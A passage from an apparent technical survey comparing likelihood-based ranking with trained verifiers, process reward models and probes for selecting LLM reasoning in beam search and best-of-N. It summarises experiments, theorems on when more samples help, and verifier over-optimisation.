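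The choice of verifier can matter much more with a different generator. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 100 samples, Zhou and colleagues' verifier reached 73.6%, while an ordinary PRM reached 23.0%, down from 43.2% with four samples.

### Probes on the generator's hidden states

The verifiers above are language models in their own right, which makes them expensive to run. A probe is much cheaper. While writing, the generator computes a hidden state for every token, a list of often thousands of numbers from which it calculates the probabilities of the next token. A simple probe takes the hidden state h at the end of a step and computes

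score = σ(w · h + b),

where training sets only the weights w and the number b. The labels can be any of those described above, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, and the generator itself doesn't change.

The probe works only with the generator whose states it was trained on. The detector that beat likelihood on reasoning questions, but not on passages with one changed fact, also used a model's internal activations.

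### The probability of a verdict

Many language-model verifiers produce their score in the same way that a generator produces its likelihood. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), the score of a step is the probability that the verifier gives to a token meaning "no error". Both scores are probabilities of text, but of different text:

- likelihood = P(reasoning | question)
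- verdict probability = P("no error" | question, reasoning)

A verifier can give "no error" a low probability after the statement "A 25% cut and a 25% rise cancel out", even if that statement is likely text. The verifier also scores every candidate by the probability of the same single token, so the score has no built-in penalty for long solutions and isn't split among different wordings, though the verifier may still have learned to favour a certain style.

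One model can compute both a verifier score and a likelihood. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, models with no special training as verifiers rated their own answers, and the probability of the verdict token ranked those answers slightly better than mean log-probability did. Training on labels adjusts the verdict probability directly.

Some verifiers write out an analysis before giving a verdict. This lets them redo a calculation or test a special case, but it takes much more computation. It also makes the verdict depend on which analysis the verifier happened to write. What we want is the probability of the verdict over all the analyses c that it could write:

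P(verdict | question, reasoning) = Σ_c P(c | question, reasoning) × P(verdict | question, reasoning, c)

A program can estimate this by sampling several analyses and averaging their verdicts, much as self-consistency estimates the total probability of an answer.

### From step scores to one score

A PRM gives a solution one score per step, but a ranking needs one number per solution. The common choices are the product, the minimum, the last score and the mean. Here are three invented solutions to one question:

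- **Solution X** has eight steps, each with a score of 0.93.
- **Solution Y** has three steps, with scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92.
- **Solution Z** has ten steps. The fourth has a score of 0.50 and the others 0.99.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.46 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.50 | X |
| Last step | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.99 | Z |
| Mean | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | Z |

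The product favours short solutions, as summed log-probability does, because every extra step multiplies the score by a number below 1. Z's doubtful fourth step barely lowers the mean because the other nine steps are good. The minimum is the score of that doubtful step, but it ignores how many other steps are doubtful, and a single step wrongly scored low can give a correct solution a low rank.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, then by the chain rule their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues use the product for this reason, and conditional reward modelling uses it by design.

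If each score already covers the whole prefix, the last score is enough, and multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Suppose the continuation value rises from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.0 as a solution progresses. The last score correctly shows that the solution has succeeded, but the product is 0.22, mostly because the problem looked hard at the start.

Ranking by the last step's score can also fail. If a verifier judges only the newest step, solution Z ranks first because its last line is fine, even if its fourth step contains an error.

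### Ranking olympiad proofs

Verifiers that write out their judgements now choose between proofs in mathematical competition. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which uses three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model to write, judge and revise proofs in ordinary language. Written verifications of proofs made up nearly 57% of the examples used to fine-tune one of the versions.

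The search accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements, eight from each of two versions, rate it as complete and correct. It ends with at most three finalists per problem, which the system ranks like this:

1. Each of the three versions judges each finalist 16 times, which makes 48 judgements.
2. Each judgement identifies what a complete solution needs and gives the proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7, as at the Olympiad.
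3. The system submits the proof with the highest mean score. If there is a tie, it submits the shorter one.

The scores are numbers in the written judgements, not token probabilities, but their mean estimates the judges' expected score over all the judgements they could write. The ranking does not use the proof's likelihood.

Moshkov and colleagues tested the 16-judgement rule on 300 proofs, with a jury of three other companies' models deciding which were correct. The rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. The search can tolerate this strictness because a wrongly accepted proof can end the search for that problem, while a wrongly rejected one stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if it finds nothing better.

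The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. The verifiers used during the search and the outside jury both estimated the total at about 32 because they gave too much credit to the proofs for problems 3 and 6. Averaging many judgements reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the judges tend to share.

### Why a verifier can add information

Cobbe and colleagues give the common explanation that verifiers help because checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. For example, substituting a number into an equation is easier than solving it. But in their experiments, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so they suspect that the verifier often relied on rough signs of a bad solution rather than a thorough check.

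A verifier can help even if checking a solution is no easier than producing one, because its labels record how attempts at the training problems turned out, information that likelihood doesn't contain. The verifier learns to predict how attempts at new problems will turn out when there is no answer key.

A verifier that reads the finished solution can also use later steps to judge earlier ones. The generator may assign high probabilities to the tokens of a bad plan, and those probabilities stay the same even if later steps show that the plan doesn't work.

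The generator's hidden states can contain more information about the text than its next-token probabilities. The probabilities are calculated from the last hidden state, so they can't contain anything about the text that the state lacks. But the state may contain signs of an error that barely affect the next word, and a probe can detect them.

All of these advantages depend on new problems resembling the training problems, and a verifier may fail on other subjects or with another generator.

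### A theorem about scaling with verification

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper, argues that methods with verification make increasingly better use of computation than methods without it. The paper uses "verifier-free" to mean training a model to imitate correct solutions from an expert, such as a stronger model. Its verifier-based methods learn from labels on the model's own solutions, and they include reinforcement learning with automatic answer checks, which needs no trained verifier.

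In the theorem, a model may write H tokens, and each method learns from n examples. The reward is 0 for each token until the model reaches a correct solution, then 1 for each token after that, so it measures speed as well as accuracy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall compared with the best available expert is

- at least H / √n for imitation, in the worst case
- at most H / n for a simple verifier-based method.

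If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall grows like √H for imitation and stays roughly constant for the verifier-based method. When H and n are both 10,000, the two expressions equal 100 and 1.

The result depends on several assumptions. Correct solutions must vary a lot in how many tokens they need, so that imitating them doesn't teach the model which ones are efficient. The model must also have a reasonable chance of writing a solution clearly better than its own average, or the labels would give it nothing better to learn from. The proof also assumes that the verifier can represent the true reward, and that the test and training problems come from the same source.

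Setlur and colleagues tested the assumptions about the model using Llama models on competition problems. About a quarter of the correct solutions were clearly better than average, as the theorem requires. Best-of-N with an outcome reward model used test-time computation about eight times as efficiently as a model trained to imitate search. But imitation was about two points more accurate on problems where the solutions varied little, so the advantage depends on the first assumption.

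The theorem supports training on correctness labels rather than on demonstrations alone when solutions vary and the labels are reliable. It doesn't show that a verifier ranks the same candidates better than likelihood does, because neither side of the comparison ranks solutions by likelihood. Likelihood ranking requires no expert solutions or correctness labels, so the theorem doesn't set a limit on how well it can do.

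## Likelihood and verifier compared in the same beam search

Measuring how much the score matters requires holding everything else fixed. The theorem prover that searched by likelihood beat systems with trained critics, but its model and training data were also different. Dalal and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using the same generators, questions and search method and changing only the score.

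### One search, two scores

The comparison used three generators, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a benchmark with ten subjects across mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At a beam width of k, the generator writes k different next paragraphs for each of the k prefixes, and the program keeps the k highest-scoring of these k² candidates. At width 1 there is one candidate, so the score has no effect. At width 4, the program ranks 16 candidates in each round.

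One score was the generator's perplexity on the question and everything written so far. The other was the probability that the newest step is correct, estimated by a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels. Those labels depend on whether sampled completions reach the correct answer, so this probability is also a rough estimate of the chance of reaching a correct answer from that step.

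Dalal and colleagues ran each setting three times. They stopped at width 4 because a single run on one subject already took about a week on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. These are the average accuracies in percent, with standard errors:

| Generator | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 71.4 ± 1.5 |
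| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.5 | 58.5 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 3.4 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 38.5 ± 2.7 |
| Qwen | PRM | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.3 | 73.9 ± 1.4 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
| Llama | PRM | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.8 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
| Mistral | PRM | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 3.3 | 47.9 ± 3.6 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

Increasing the beam width from 1 to 4 changed accuracy by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points with perplexity ranking, and by +3.4, +6.2 and +8.9 points with PRM ranking.

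The losses are less certain than the gains. If we treat the results at the two widths as independent, Llama's loss of 5.4 points has a standard error of 3.6 and Mistral's loss of 3.9 points has a standard error of 3.1, so chance could explain both. At width 4, the PRM beat perplexity by 3.7, 11.1 and 12.7 points, with standard errors of 2.0, 4.2 and 4.6, so each gain is about twice its standard error or more.

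This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, because the standard errors include differences between subjects that would mostly cancel if we compared each subject with itself. The width-1 results also suggest this. They come from running the same procedure twice, and the averages differ by at most 0.5 points even though their standard errors are between 1.0 and 2.7. Still, the errors grow with width under perplexity, which Dalal and colleagues attribute to selection by noise. The results are good evidence that perplexity did not help these generators, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

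Perplexity may also have done badly partly because the average log-probability included the question's tokens. Suppose a question has 200 tokens with a mean log-probability of −1.5, and the model's own text averages −0.2. A prefix with 50 tokens of reasoning then scores −1.24, and one with 100 tokens scores −1.07, even if the reasoning is equally good. The longer prefix scores higher because the added text is easier to predict than the question. Other kinds of likelihood search may do better. In tests by Talwar and colleagues, ranking equal-length prefixes by summed log-probability raised accuracy on MATH500.

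The PRM helped most with Mistral, the weakest generator. Dalal and colleagues suggest that verifiers are especially useful when the generator is weak, but this PRM was itself built from a Mistral model, which may have made it better at scoring Mistral's text. The experiment also doesn't include majority voting with the same amount of computation, so it shows that the PRM guides this search better than likelihood does, but not that this search is the best use of the computation.

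### Close scores and wrong choices

Dalal and colleagues examined individual choices in one setting, where Mistral answered high-school biology questions and the search ranked paths by perplexity. Accuracy fell from 63.0% at beam width 1 to 59.7% at width 4. On one question, the search chose a path ending in the wrong option, C, which scored −3.041, over a path ending in the right option, A, which scored −3.050.

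In 44.3% of the 2,770 selections in this setting, the margin between the best two candidates was below 0.1. Dalal and colleagues treat these selections as nearly random. They recommend checking margins in a small trial before running a wide search, since the check doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

However, small margins do not necessarily mean a score is bad. The best two of 16 scores tend to be close together, and both candidates may lead to the right answer. Except in the last round, a search of width 4 keeps both of them, so their order doesn't matter. To know whether 44% is high, we would need the same figure for the PRM.

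On 25 questions that the search answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4, the wrong path consistently had the better perplexity. But a wider search for low perplexity should usually find a path with lower perplexity, whether or not that path reaches the right answer. The width-4 path would probably also have the better perplexity on questions where width 4 corrected a mistake.

### The best of many noisy scores

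Dalal and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of one round:

score = quality + noise

The noise is independent for each candidate and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Exactly one of the n candidates is correct, and its quality is Δ higher than that of the others.

The chance that the noise in one score exceeds some level t is roughly exp(−t² / 2σ²). Among n − 1 wrong candidates, we therefore expect about (n − 1) × exp(−t² / 2σ²) to exceed it. This number falls to one at

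t = σ√(2 log(n − 1)),

so the luckiest wrong candidate gets a bonus of about this size. The correct candidate gets no bonus on average, because its noise is a single draw. Its expected score is higher than that of the best wrong candidate only if

Δ > σ√(2 log(n − 1)).

Solving for n gives the largest pool that Dalal and colleagues expect to be useful:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Their search ranks k² candidates, so the largest useful width is the square root of this number, rounded down.

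| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The limit rises very quickly as the score improves, so they advise improving the score before widening the beam. They place perplexity far below Δ/σ = 1, where the largest useful pool is about 2 and the largest useful width is 1. For the PRM, they put the largest useful width at 4 or more.

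These placements are inferred from the accuracy results, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. The results are therefore consistent with the formula but do not test it. The experiment also never reached a width at which the PRM stopped helping all three generators.

The formula also overestimates the bonus for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.33σ, while the true average is 1.74σ. Dalal and colleagues have a more exact version that gives 1.77σ, but they derive the limit on n from the rougher formula.

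### Testing the model

The larger problem is that the model compares the correct candidate's average score with the best wrong score, which does not measure how often the search chooses correctly. We can calculate that frequency directly for Δ/σ = 1, where the largest useful pool is supposedly 2.6. The middle columns below assume one correct candidate in every pool, as Dalal and colleagues do. In the last two columns, each candidate independently has a 50% chance of being correct.

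| Candidates | One correct: top score | One correct: random pick | Half correct: top score | Half correct: random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

When one of n candidates is correct, the chance that it scores highest falls from 0.76 to 0.26 as n grows. This chance is always higher than the 1/n chance of picking it at random, and the ratio between the two increases with n. The correct candidate's score has the same noise as each wrong one's and a higher centre, so it is more likely than any of them to come first, however noisy the scores are.

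Accuracy falls in these columns only because every larger pool adds wrong candidates and no correct ones. A real generator adds correct ones too. If it writes a correct candidate half the time, about eight of 16 attempts will be correct, and the highest-scoring of those eight also benefits from luck. Accuracy then rises with every increase in the pool, even at sizes far above the supposed limit.

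Equal Gaussian noise alone therefore cannot make selection worse than random choice. It can make the benefit too small for an experiment to detect, which may explain the Qwen result with perplexity.

Dalal and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They call their limit conservative because real pools can have several correct candidates, and because a beam that keeps k prefixes loses the correct one only if at least k wrong ones outscore it. They also prove an upper limit on how often a wrong candidate comes first, but it is loose. With Δ/σ = 3 and 16 candidates, the limit is 57% and the actual rate is 13%. We can use a conservative limit to tell when search is safe, but not to explain why a search lost accuracy.

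### When more samples help

A more general condition uses the calibration curve, the share of candidates that are correct at each score. Take one question and N independently written solutions, and suppose for simplicity that no two have the same score. Write c(s) for the share of solutions with score s that are correct. The proof has three steps:

1. Once we know a solution's score, the scores of the others tell us nothing more about whether it is correct. If the highest score is s, the solution that best-of-N returns is therefore correct with probability c(s).
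2. The accuracy of best-of-N is the average of c(highest score) over all the sets of N solutions that the generator might write.
3. If the generator writes one more solution, the highest score either stays the same or rises. If the calibration curve never falls as the score rises, c(highest score) also stays the same or rises, and so does its average.

So accuracy strictly increases with N if the calibration curve strictly rises. Accuracy can fall only if the curve falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring solutions are less often right than some lower-scoring ones. Even then, rises elsewhere on the curve may outweigh the drop.

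Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the accuracy:

accuracy = N × p × average of H(Y)^(N − 1)

Here p is the share of solutions that are correct, Y is the score of a random correct solution, and H(Y) is the share of all solutions that score below it. Any of the N solutions could have the highest score. A given solution is both correct and highest-scoring if it is correct, which has probability p, and the other N − 1 all score lower. As N grows, the accuracy approaches the share of solutions at the very top of the score range that are correct.

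Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect solutions are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and correct solutions score Δ higher on average. Each increase of σ in a solution's score then multiplies the odds that it is correct by exp(Δ/σ). The probability of correctness always rises with the score, so more independent samples always help.

The curve can turn down if wrong solutions have more variable scores than correct ones. Suppose half the solutions are correct, Δ is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for correct solutions and 2 for wrong ones. Then 69% of the solutions that score 1 above the average wrong solution are correct, compared with only 14% of those that score 4 above it. Something similar could happen with likelihood, since a model that starts repeating itself can produce wrong text with a very high average log-probability.

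A score can even rank most pairs correctly and still make a large best-of-N worse than no selection. Suppose we sort the possible solutions to one question by score into four equal groups, with ties inside a group broken at random:

| Group | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 20% |
| Second | 50% |
| Third | 80% |
| Highest scores | 40% |

A random correct solution outscores a random wrong one 61% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring sample raises accuracy from 47.5% with one random sample to 53.1% with 2 samples, but accuracy then falls to 50.7% with 4 and 40.4% with 16. With 16 samples, the chosen solution nearly always comes from the top-scoring group. The 61% figure depends on the whole range of scores, while the result of a wide search depends mainly on the highest scores.

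This condition applies to each question separately. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, plot the accuracy of best-of-N on individual MATH500 questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to generate answers and a reward model to score them. The average over questions rises smoothly, while the curves for single questions spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. As N grows, the choice on a question can become reliably right or reliably wrong, so average accuracy can rise even when selection lowers accuracy on some questions.

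Mixing easy and hard questions can also make a score look better than it is. Iyengar measured this effect for a verifier of software fixes. A random correct fix outscored a random wrong one 79% of the time when the pair was drawn from all tasks, and 75% of the time when both fixes were for the same task. The difference was small, so the verifier's scores depended mostly on the fix itself.

Most of the benefit of best-of-N comes early. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that, in the median set, accuracy was within about three points of its best value by ten samples.

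### What beam search adds

The candidates in a beam search are unfinished, so the relevant curve shows the average continuation value at each score. A prefix's continuation value is the average value of its possible next steps, weighted by how often the generator writes each one.

Suppose a search keeps only one prefix, samples several next steps and takes the one with the highest score. If the curve for these steps never falls, then by the best-of-N argument the chosen step has at least the average continuation value, so choosing it cannot lower the expected chance of success. If this holds at every prefix, the whole search is at least as accurate as ordinary sampling.

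Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of comparison that a beam has to make when it keeps several prefixes. Some candidates differ only in their last step, while others come from separate attempts with different methods and wording. A score could rank the continuations of each prefix well but overrate all the continuations of one prefix. At width 4, four of those continuations could fill the beam, leaving the search with only one line of reasoning. Best-of-N can't lose variety this way because its solutions are independent.

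Sharing a prefix is also why beam search can gain so much. In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) paused 64 attempts at a hard AIME problem midway and ranked them with a small trained scorer that reads the generator's hidden states. Independent attempts were right 6.2% of the time, compared with 87.5% for 64 continuations of the top-ranked prefix. On another hard problem, the rate rose from 1.6% to 39.1%.

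These two examples were selected, and choosing a bad prefix would have multiplied a mistake just as effectively. Yang and colleagues warn that committing to one prefix easily leads to confident wrong answers. Their full method therefore keeps a pool of up to 256 attempts and replaces only the worst 16 at a time. It also waits until an attempt has 12,000 tokens before branching from it, because early scores are too noisy.

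Permanent deletion adds another risk because later rounds can't restore a good prefix. Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) bound the resulting loss in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*. Let B be the largest possible difference between a prefix's score and the score of its best completion. When the search deletes the prefix of the best result, it keeps another prefix that scored at least as high. The deleted prefix's best completion scores at most B above the deleted prefix, and the kept prefix's best completion scores at most B below the kept prefix. The deletion therefore lowers the final score by at most 2B, plus anything the search loses later by missing the kept prefix's best completion. This bound applies to the final score, so it is useful only if that score is a good measure of correctness.

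Differences between scores also tend to matter more as the pool grows. In Zhang and colleagues' beam searches, their verifier's lead over the others widened as the number of samples rose from 4 to 100. The larger verifier in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also had its clearest advantage when the search generated more continuations per prefix. We would expect this if a search with a larger pool chooses more often from the top of the score range.

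### Replacing likelihood with a test of deduction

*Deductive Beam Search* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also replaced likelihood in a step-level beam search, two years before Dalal and colleagues. The ordinary version adds up the log-probabilities of the steps, while this one multiplies the outputs of a small verifier that estimates whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps.

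They trained the verifier without human labels, in two stages:

1. A program took correct solutions to arithmetic problems and made three wrong versions of a step. One had a changed number, one was a later step moved forward, and one came from an unrelated problem. The verifier learned to score the original above all three.
2. Llama2-7b wrote ten possible next steps, and the first-stage verifier picked out the one whose score dropped most. This step replaced the version with the changed number, and training continued.

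The search keeps five prefixes and samples ten continuations of each. These are the results on grade-school problems:

| Method | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Llama2-70b | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 22.0% | 35.6% | 41.7% | 68.8% |
| Deductive beam search | 31.2% | 43.2% | 58.3% | 75.9% |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 28.1% | 42.0% | 64.8% | 81.3% |
| Beam search with a vote | 32.1% | 45.2% | 67.6% | 83.5% |

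Search guided by the verifier did much better than always taking the most probable token, but a plain vote beat it with the two stronger generators. With Llama2-7b, the search used about twice as many tokens as the vote. A version that kept only one prefix used fewer tokens than the vote and still beat it, scoring 29.3%. Adding a vote at the end of the search improved results with every generator.

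None of these rows is a beam search ranked by likelihood, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the score. Zhu and colleagues separately compare the two scores on solutions that ChatGPT wrote by always taking the most probable token. Correct solutions scored 4% higher than wrong ones by the model's own confidence and 17% higher by the verifier. But each problem had only one solution, so both gaps may partly reflect how hard the problems were. The scores also have different scales, so a percentage difference is a poor measure of how well each one ranks solutions.

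They tested ranking more directly by mixing each of 500 reference steps with nine steps from Llama2-7b. The verifier ranked the reference step first 41% of the time and in the top five 86% of the time. ChatGPT's figures on the same steps were 32% and 67%, and random ranking would give 10% and 50%. However, the verifier was trained to prefer reference steps to Llama's, so it may have learned to recognise the style of the reference steps. Some of Llama's steps may also have been correct.

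### Newer models, and images

The generators in these two comparisons are old and don't reason at length. Yang and colleagues tested three newer reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four mathematics competitions and GPQA. Two of their baselines stop weak attempts early and then take a vote. Fu and colleagues' method uses token confidence, while STEP uses the trained scorer that reads hidden states. STEP was more accurate in nine of the 15 combinations of model and test, less accurate in five and equal in one, with an average lead of about one point. The two methods also have different rules for when to stop an attempt, so this small lead may not come from the score. The study did not include a beam search ranked by likelihood.

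A beam search used the same scorer as STEP and filled the freed places with new continuations of good prefixes. It beat STEP in 12 of the 15 combinations and tied in the other three, with an average gain of about 1.4 points. Changing the search therefore mattered at least as much here as changing the score.

Outside reasoning, Gao and colleagues compared likelihood with seven other scores in the same beam search for generating images from text. The others included models of human preference, a measure of how well an image matches its caption, and a program that checks for the requested objects. Searching with a given score produced the best results when the images were judged by that same score. On GenEval, a separate benchmark that checks the number, colour and position of objects, the generator scored 57 without search, 60 with likelihood and 67 with the best preference model. It also scored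 60 with the object-checking program, which raised accuracy on positions from 16% to 31%, while likelihood lowered it to 14%.

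## Where verifier-guided search goes wrong

The PRM in Dalal and colleagues' experiment ranked at most 16 candidates at a time. A verifier has more chances to make a serious mistake in a larger search, on a longer solution, or on a subject it wasn't trained on. A user can check for most of these failures on a small set of questions with known answers before running a large search.

### Deleting every usable prefix

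Yu and colleagues compared step-level beam search with repeated sampling, which generates solutions independently. Both methods produced between 1 and 32 finished solutions per problem. The study measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. It used two verifiers, one that estimated continuation value and a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels.

On grade-school problems, PRM-guided search led repeated sampling by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by the time each method produced 16 solutions, and led by about 5 points at 32. On competition problems, search guided by the value model lost its lead at only 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

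The table shows results for one generator, DeepSeekMath 7B, by the difficulty of the competition problem. Each number is the search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
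| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The large search did worst on the hard problems, where people most want search to help. The comparison also favors the search in one way, because the search wrote eight continuations of every prefix it kept and so generated roughly eight times as much text for the same number of finished solutions. However, coverage matters directly only to someone who can check every answer. Anyone else has to pick one of the 32 solutions, and the study didn't test that choice.

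Repeated sampling catches up because each independent attempt is another chance to find a correct solution. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, 32 attempts will include a correct one 81% of the time. In a beam search, many of the surviving paths share their opening steps, so one bad selection can make them all fail. Most of the failed searches that Yu and colleagues examined discarded every usable prefix in a single round.

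Generating more candidates didn't solve the problem. Yu and colleagues let the verifiers choose from up to 256 first steps. As the pool grew, it contained a usable step for more problems, but the verifiers' success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

Yu and colleagues also tried choosing the survivors partly at random, with a softmax that gives higher-scoring prefixes a better chance. At the highest temperature they tested, selection was nearly random, since prefixes scoring 0 and 1 would have almost the same chance. This kept at least one usable prefix more often than taking the top eight did, by 6.1 points on competition problems and 11.2 points on the Level 5 problems with no Level 5 training. The measure favours variety, because one usable prefix among eight counts as a success, and they didn't run complete searches this way. Still, a verifier that does worse than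 nearly random selection on this measure is probably filling the beam with prefixes that make variations of the same mistake.

Researchers can detect early pruning by running the search on about 50 questions with known answers, saving both the kept and deleted prefixes from the first few rounds, and having the generator finish each one 8 to 16 times. The search has a problem if completions of deleted prefixes are correct as often as completions of kept ones, or if the search often deletes every prefix that produced a correct completion. The average success rates are the more reliable sign, because a single success may be luck.

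### Selecting too hard on the score

A search can also lose accuracy by finding candidates that the verifier overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this over-optimisation in a 2023 study of reward models for human preferences. They treated one reward model as the true standard, trained others to imitate it, and selected outputs by the imitations' scores. As they selected more strongly, the standard model's score first rose and then fell.

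*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same pattern in best-of-N. As in Iyengar's formula, a larger N gives more weight to the highest scores, so more samples can hurt only if quality falls somewhere as the score rises.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows four patterns as N grows: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. So over-optimisation is not certain, despite the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

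The theorem is also too broad, because it rules out more than one turning point in Best-of-N's performance as samples are added, for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose the correct solutions are those scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N is then right 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000. The conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which may be common, but users should still test the sample budgets they plan to use.

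Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting from examples with both a verifier score and a true score. The setting can be N or the strength of a softmax that picks among the N samples at random, as Yu and colleagues did with prefixes. Such methods can stop the selection before it does harm, but they don't make the verifier more accurate.

Detecting over-optimisation in best-of-N takes little extra work. Generate M solutions, say 64, to each labelled question and sort them from the lowest score to the highest. If someone drew N of them at random, the solution in position i would have the highest score with probability

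C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up over the correct solutions gives the accuracy of best-of-N for every N up to 64, with no further sampling. If average accuracy peaks at 8 and then falls, use 8.

### Over-optimisation at every step

A beam search selects by score in every round, so it can over-optimise many times within one solution. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, from August 2026, gives a lower bound on how often one selection goes wrong. Suppose a search keeps only the top prefix, and the verifier's scores contain independent, normally distributed noise. With U usable prefixes and W unusable ones,

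P(the top prefix is unusable) ≥ Φ(a)^U × [1 − Φ(a + g)^W]

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, and g is the largest lead any usable prefix has over any unusable one before noise is added, in standard deviations. The first factor is the chance that no usable prefix gets a noise bonus above a. The second is the chance that at least one unusable prefix gets a bonus above a + g, which is then enough to beat every usable prefix. The bound holds for any a, so we can choose the a that maximizes it.

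If g is 1, the search picks an unusable prefix at least 4% of the time when 8 of 16 prefixes are usable, and at least 29% of the time when only 2 are. The same verifier therefore fails more often with a weak generator, which produces fewer usable prefixes, and the failures accumulate over the rounds.

However, choosing at random from the second pool would fail 88% of the time. Like Dalal and colleagues' model, the bound shows that a noisy score often selects wrongly, but it doesn't show that the score does worse than random choice. Harm more plausibly comes from an error that many similar prefixes share, such as when a verifier overrates one mistaken method.

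The paper's remedy, maximin search, targets these shared errors. Instead of keeping the prefixes with the highest scores, it keeps the set that maximises

total score − B × √(sum of the similarities between all pairs of kept prefixes)

The similarities come from the PRM's internal representations and lie between 0 and 1. The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each prefix paired with itself. Four near-copies therefore have a sum of 16 and a penalty of 4B, while four unrelated prefixes have a sum of 4 and a penalty of 2B. If B is 0.2, a set of four near-copies scoring 0.80 each gets 3.20 − 0.80 = 2.40. A set of four unrelated prefixes scoring 0.72 each gets 2.88 − 0.40 = 2.48, so the search keeps the unrelated prefixes.

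If similar prefixes have similar errors and B limits the overall size of the error, the penalty is the most by which the scores could overstate the set's total quality. The search therefore maximises the set's total quality in this worst case.

These are the results with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and a budget of 64, in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, grade school | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, grade school | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 |
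|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search by likelihood | 84.9 | 75.2 | 84.7 | 53.0 |
| Best-of-N by PRM | 88.4 | 76.8 | 89.6 | 65.8 |
| Beam search by PRM | 87.5 | 76.6 | 91.4 | 66.4 |
| Maximin search | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.2 | 70.2 |

Maximin search changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +4.4 points compared with ordinary PRM beam search, including the runs with a budget of 16. The average gain was 1.9 points, with almost no extra running time. The paper's headline gain of 17% to 35% is a relative improvement that includes the small AIME tests, where a few more correct answers can nearly double the score. The accuracies in the paper give average relative gains of only 3% to 28%, depending on the generator and the budget.

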